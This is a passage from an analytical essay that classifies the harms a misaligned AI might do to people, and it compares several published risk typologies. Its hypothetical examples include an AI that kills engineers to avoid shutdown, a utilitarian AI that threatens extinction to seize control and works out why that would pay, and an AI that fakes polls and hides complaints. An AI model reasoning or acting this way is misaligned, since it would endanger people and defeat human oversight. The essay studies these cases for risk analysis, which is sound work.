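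Strawson's lecture suggests another reply. He describes an "objective attitude" that we sometimes take towards people who are deranged or very young. We see them as people to manage, treat or train. We may fear or pity them, but while our attitude is wholly objective, we don't resent them or feel grateful to them. This seems a sensible way to regard an AI, and it lets us set aside blame, but the other person's aims still matter. Suppose a confused patient keeps pulling a workman off a ladder. A nurse may not blame the patient, but she still needs to know whether he wants to hurt the workman or believes the ladder is about to collapse. If he is worried about the ladder, showing him that it is sound might stop him.

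Like the three categories of harm, these definitions apply only to AIs with reasonably stable goals.

### How the two schemes cross

An AI's attitude doesn't determine what role harm plays in its plans. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that ignores humanity and moves its activities into space. There it might build a Dyson sphere, a shell of structures around the Sun that captures its light. If the sphere shades Earth and people freeze, the harm is incidental. If people attack the sphere or try to build a competing AI, the first AI would probably sterilize Earth, and that harm would be instrumental.

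Turchin and Denkenberger write that the AI would "stop being indifferent" once people threatened it. By the definitions in the table, its attitude wouldn't change, because its goal still wouldn't depend on people. It would respond the same way to an asteroid heading for the sphere.

Goodwill is also compatible with more than one kind of harm. Strawson lists excuses people give without denying that they caused an injury, including "He hadn't realized" and "It was the only way". The first would excuse harm done as a by-product, and the second would excuse harm done as a means to an end. Either can be true of someone who wished the victim well.

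A benevolent AI could offer the second excuse for something terrible. In another of Turchin and Denkenberger's examples, a utilitarian AI builds a doomsday weapon and threatens to use it unless people hand over control of the world. It does this because it expects to govern much better than they do. Suppose it gives the present state of affairs a value of 0, human extinction −1, and its own rule W, and it thinks there is only a 1% chance that people will give in. If they refuse, it will carry out the threat. Blackmail is then worth

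0.01 × W − 0.99 × 1

This is above zero whenever W is greater than 99. An AI that counted everyone who might live in a well-governed galaxy could easily set W much higher than that. It would then make the threat even though it expected to kill everyone 99 times out of 100. Its attitude is benevolent, because its goal depends on how well people's lives go, but it would use the threat of extinction as a means.

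## Stretching the categories, adding a fourth, or asking two questions

The categories a typology needs depend on what it is for. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) gives the example of sorting computers. Buyers who want raw speed need categories based on processors and memory, while those who care about everyday use need categories based on the interface and how many programs can run at once. Neither scheme is the correct one, so the first step is to decide who will use the typology and for what.

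Here the users are people trying to work out what a misaligned AI would do to us and what might stop it. For them, a typology of harm should meet four standards:

1. It covers every case.
2. It puts each case in only one place.
3. Different people sort the same case in the same way.
4. Knowing where a case belongs tells the user something useful.

The first two standards are part of how Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy. They also want a taxonomy to be concise and to distinguish cases clearly, and they note that these aims can conflict. A typology whose only category was "harm" would meet the first three standards but be useless. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) consider it an open problem whether a typology of AI incidents can meet the first two standards without becoming too coarse to be informative.

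The third standard is hard to meet. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) labeled 1,331 AI incidents involving children and compared different coders' labels on a random sample of 150. The coders agreed acceptably well about the kind of harm, but only moderately about how the system had failed.

The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. The correction matters when one category is very common. If two people each label 90% of harms "instrumental" and the rest "incidental" at random, they will agree 82% of the time. If their real labels agree 85% of the time, alpha is only about 0.17, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The role a harm plays in an AI's plans is more like a way of failing than a kind of injury, so we should expect people to disagree about it fairly often.

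### Widening "terminal"

The simplest way to classify the hard cases is to keep three categories and let "terminal" cover any goal whose fulfillment is bad for people. The AI that takes a woman's evenings and the AI that wants everyone constantly content would then both do terminal harm.

This closes the gap, but it puts an AI that dotes on people in the same category as one that tortures them. If people showed each AI that its treatment was making them miserable, the torturer would do more of the same, while the doting AI would change its methods, because misery is the opposite of its goal. Someone who knew only that both harms were terminal could not predict this difference.

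The wider definition also covers AIs that have no interest in people. Suppose an AI wants every atom on Earth to be part of a computer. Some of those atoms are in people, so achieving the goal would be very bad for them, and their deaths would count as terminal harm. But the typology should separate an indifferent AI like this from a hostile one. We could limit the wider definition to goals about people, but we would then need to ask a second question about every case.

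### Adding constitutive harm

A fourth category for constitutive harm would separate the doting AI from the torturer. The four categories together would also cover every harm that an AI with goals could do to people, since any harm is either something the AI seeks as harm, part of what it seeks, a means to what it seeks, or none of these.

Some harms would still fit two categories. If the AI that wants the woman's evenings also shows her advertisements to pay for its servers, her lost evenings are both part of its goal and a means to it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) solves a similar problem by putting each scenario in the first category that fits. If we check for terminal harm first, then constitutive, instrumental and incidental, her lost evenings count as constitutive.

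The third standard is harder to apply, because we need a theory of what is good for people before we can call something a harm. This hardly matters for the starving farmers, since starving is bad for them on every plausible theory. But constitutive harm often comes from an AI giving people something that looks like a real good, such as contentment or safety, and the theories differ on these cases.

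People who disagree about this can still classify harms conditionally. A hedonist can accept that *if* losing the ability to grieve is a harm, it is a constitutive one, because nobody can grieve while constantly content. Sidhu and colleagues describe a scheme for classifying AI failures in which annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". A typology of harm could similarly have a "disputed" mark. The hedonist and her critics could then agree on the label while still disagreeing about whether to count the harm in the total.

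A fourth category would not help with harms that already fit the other three. Ben's confinement and the killing of the engineers, for example, would still share a label.

### Two questions and a grid

We could instead ask two separate questions. Is the AI's goal about people? And what role does the harm play? Together, the answers form a grid:

| | Terminal | Constitutive | Instrumental | Incidental |
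|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal about people** | An AI that wants people to suffer tortures prisoners | An AI that wants constant contentment leaves people unable to grieve | An AI that wants Ben to be safe locks him in his house | An AI that wants contentment uses a drug that damages people's livers |
| **Goal not about people** | *Empty* | An AI that wants every atom on Earth to be part of a computer uses the atoms in people | An AI that wants digits of pi kills the engineers who could switch it off | The same AI covers farmland with data centers, and the farmers starve |

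One cell is empty because an AI that seeks harm to people for its own sake has a goal about people.

The grid separates cases that either question alone would group together. Ben and the engineers are in the same column but different rows, because only Ben's AI has a goal that concerns the person it harms. The torturer and the contentment-seeker are in the same row but different columns. They would be in the same cell if the grid had only three columns and used the wider meaning of "terminal", so it needs the fourth category too.

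The absence test can give the wrong row. An AI that wants humanity to be extinct would be satisfied by an empty planet, so by that test its goal is not about people, and its killings would belong in the empty cell. A better question is whether the AI would take any special interest in a few people on a remote island who could neither help nor hinder anything else it wanted. The AI that wants extinction would hunt them down, and the pi-computing AI would ignore them. The AI that wants every atom would kill them for their atoms, but it would have no more interest in them than in the island's rocks, so it belongs in the bottom row.

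By this test, the goal "No human being is ever in pain" belongs in the top row, because an AI with that goal would have a reason to treat an islander's toothache. The absence test is still useful afterwards, because it shows that this AI would be just as satisfied if the islander were dead.

The grid sorts individual harms by the goal behind them, not whole AIs, because an AI with several goals can do harm in both rows. In *AI 2027*, some of Consensus-1's drives require human-like admirers, but it kills people because they are in the way of its factories, so the killing belongs in the bottom row.

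People can agree on which row an AI's goal belongs in even when they disagree about what is good for us. A hedonist and Nozick might never agree on whether electrodes in the brain harm a woman who feels wonderful, but they could readily agree that the AI's goal is about people. They could then agree on some of what the AI would do, such as going to some trouble to keep people content. Like the removal test, though, the grid works best for AIs whose goals we already know.

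The grid is also harder to remember than three words, and it could keep growing. To find out whether Ben's guardian would listen to evidence of his misery, someone could split the top row by the AI's attitude, into mistaken care and concern without care, which would make twelve cells. Nickerson and colleagues warn that a scheme with too many distinctions becomes hard to understand and apply, and twelve is probably too many for most purposes.

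### Where other schemes would put contented captives

Suppose an AI takes over the world and keeps everyone alive, healthy and content in pleasant enclosures that they can never leave. Published typologies would classify this outcome very differently, and some have no category for it.

Critch and Tsimerman classify *omnicides*, meaning events that kill all or almost all humans, by who intended them. Their five categories are omnicides intended by nobody, by states, by other institutions, by individuals and by an AI. With the first-match rule, the case of a terrorist who builds an AI to wipe out humanity belongs under individuals, because that category comes before AI. The scheme meets the first two standards for the events it covers, but it does not cover the case of the captives, because they are alive.

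One of Critch and Tsimerman's own stories includes almost exactly this situation. After a war, the surviving humans live under the control of two AIs. Their lives are pleasant and entertaining, and many of them fall in love with AI systems whose job is to placate them. The omnicide comes only later, when the AIs no longer need people and harvest them for building materials and fuel. If the story had ended a few paragraphs earlier, it would have contained no omnicide for the scheme to classify.

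Critch and Tsimerman write that leaving out other harms is not a judgment about their importance. They also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. Their scheme would therefore not cover an AI that kept a last generation comfortable but childless, even though humanity would end.

The common division into misuse, misalignment and accident covers captivity but may place it in two categories. Grace illustrates the general difficulty by imagining an AI that advises businesses. It makes its customers rich, but over several centuries it gains control of everything and fills the universe with nominally successful 21st-century companies. One business owner suspects this will happen but buys the AI anyway because it will make his business thrive. The outcome suggests misalignment because the AI's strange values shaped it, but also misuse because the owner knowingly chose it.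 For the lawmakers who left the decision to him, it may have been an accident. Grace concludes that outcomes come from the interplay of many choices, so they need not reflect any one party's values.

The labels could still be useful in such a case, since removing the AI's strange values would probably have saved the future whatever the owner chose. But sorting by who wanted the outcome has another problem, because the AI could change the label by changing people's minds. The AI wanted the captivity, so it is misalignment. If the captives have come to want it too, it also fits Grace's definition of misuse, which is that the people involved wanted the outcome.

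Google DeepMind's safety researchers avoid this by asking what the developers intended. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to the kind of remedy each needs. They stress that this is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover everything. An AI is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover any case where the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training. A chatbot makes a mistake if it jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral. Agreeing with a user because raters rewarded agreement counts as misalignment, even if the chatbot couldn't explain why it agreed.

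Shah and colleagues therefore list sycophancy beside scheming. In one of their examples, which is close to the case of our captives, an AI helps to plan a city where every neighborhood has the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike the plan but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it fakes polls and hides complaints. The captives' AI would be misaligned in the same way, unless its developers had wanted people in enclosures.

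Grouping these cases makes sense if one remedy works for all of them. Shah and colleagues propose such a remedy, in which overseers learn everything the AI knew when it acted and approve only what they would endorse with that knowledge. This would help against both a schemer and a flatterer, but an overseer who judged by people's satisfaction would still need to know which one she was dealing with.

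In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into a database at MIT. They found that some frameworks described causes and others harms, and that neither kind fitted well into the other, so they built two typologies to use together. One records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The other sorts risks into 24 subdomains of hazard and harm.

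The captivity would count as caused by an AI, intentional and occurring after deployment. It could fit either the subdomain for loss of human agency or the one for AIs that pursue their own goals in conflict with ours. Slattery and colleagues accept such overlaps, but their coders chose the single most relevant subdomain for each risk, and two coders could easily choose differently here. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way.

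Their definition of "intentional" also hides the differences between the columns of the grid. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a pi-computing AI that foresaw the farmers' starvation would get the same label as the torturer. This is reasonable for a database that covers everything from biased loan decisions to weapons, but the label would not help anyone predict what either AI would do next.

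The captives fit most clearly into schemes that sort by outcome. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is stuck in a form with little or no value. According to the EA Forum, Ord then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them (none, some, or most or all). If the captives' contentment means that they want to stay, theirs is a "desired" dystopia. If the AI had drugged them until they stopped protesting, the dystopia would have changed from enforced to desired without getting any better.

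*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* instead considers how much influence people have. Its three endpoints are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. The captives would count as permanently disempowered however they felt about it. The paper concludes that deaths alone cannot measure how severe a catastrophe is. It also acknowledges that deciding which kinds of influence matter takes value judgments, so this scheme still requires deciding what is good for people.

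Sorting by outcome leaves out the AI's reasons, though. An AI that wanted people to be content and one that fenced them in to protect its factories could both leave humanity permanently disempowered. But people would be in much more danger from the second AI if it found a way to protect its factories with fewer resources.

### Leaving the three categories alone

There is a good case for keeping the three categories as they are. "Terminal, instrumental and incidental" is easy to remember, and most harms fit, including most of those done by AIs with goals about people. A fourth category or a second question would make everyone learn more just to classify a few cases.

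Those cases may also be rare. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, lists 12 speakers as arguing that misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. One premise of this argument is that most possible goals have no place for humans. If so, an AI with a randomly chosen goal would probably be indifferent to us, and we would need a typology designed for indifferent AIs.

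But developers don't choose goals at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet chatbots rarely produce it, because they learned from human writing. They also learned from human ratings, which makes goals about people more likely than a count of possible goals suggests. Greenblatt's low estimate for active motives is better evidence that these goals matter less, but it leaves out people who end up alive and captive.

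People who prefer the three categories can keep them and still use the grid. Sidhu and colleagues point out that several typologies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions, whereas conflicting definitions of an AI incident cause trouble because laws attach duties to them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, already hosts more than one typology. Someone studying data centers that displace farms could use only the three categories, while someone studying an AI that had locked a man in his house could also ask whether its goal was about him.
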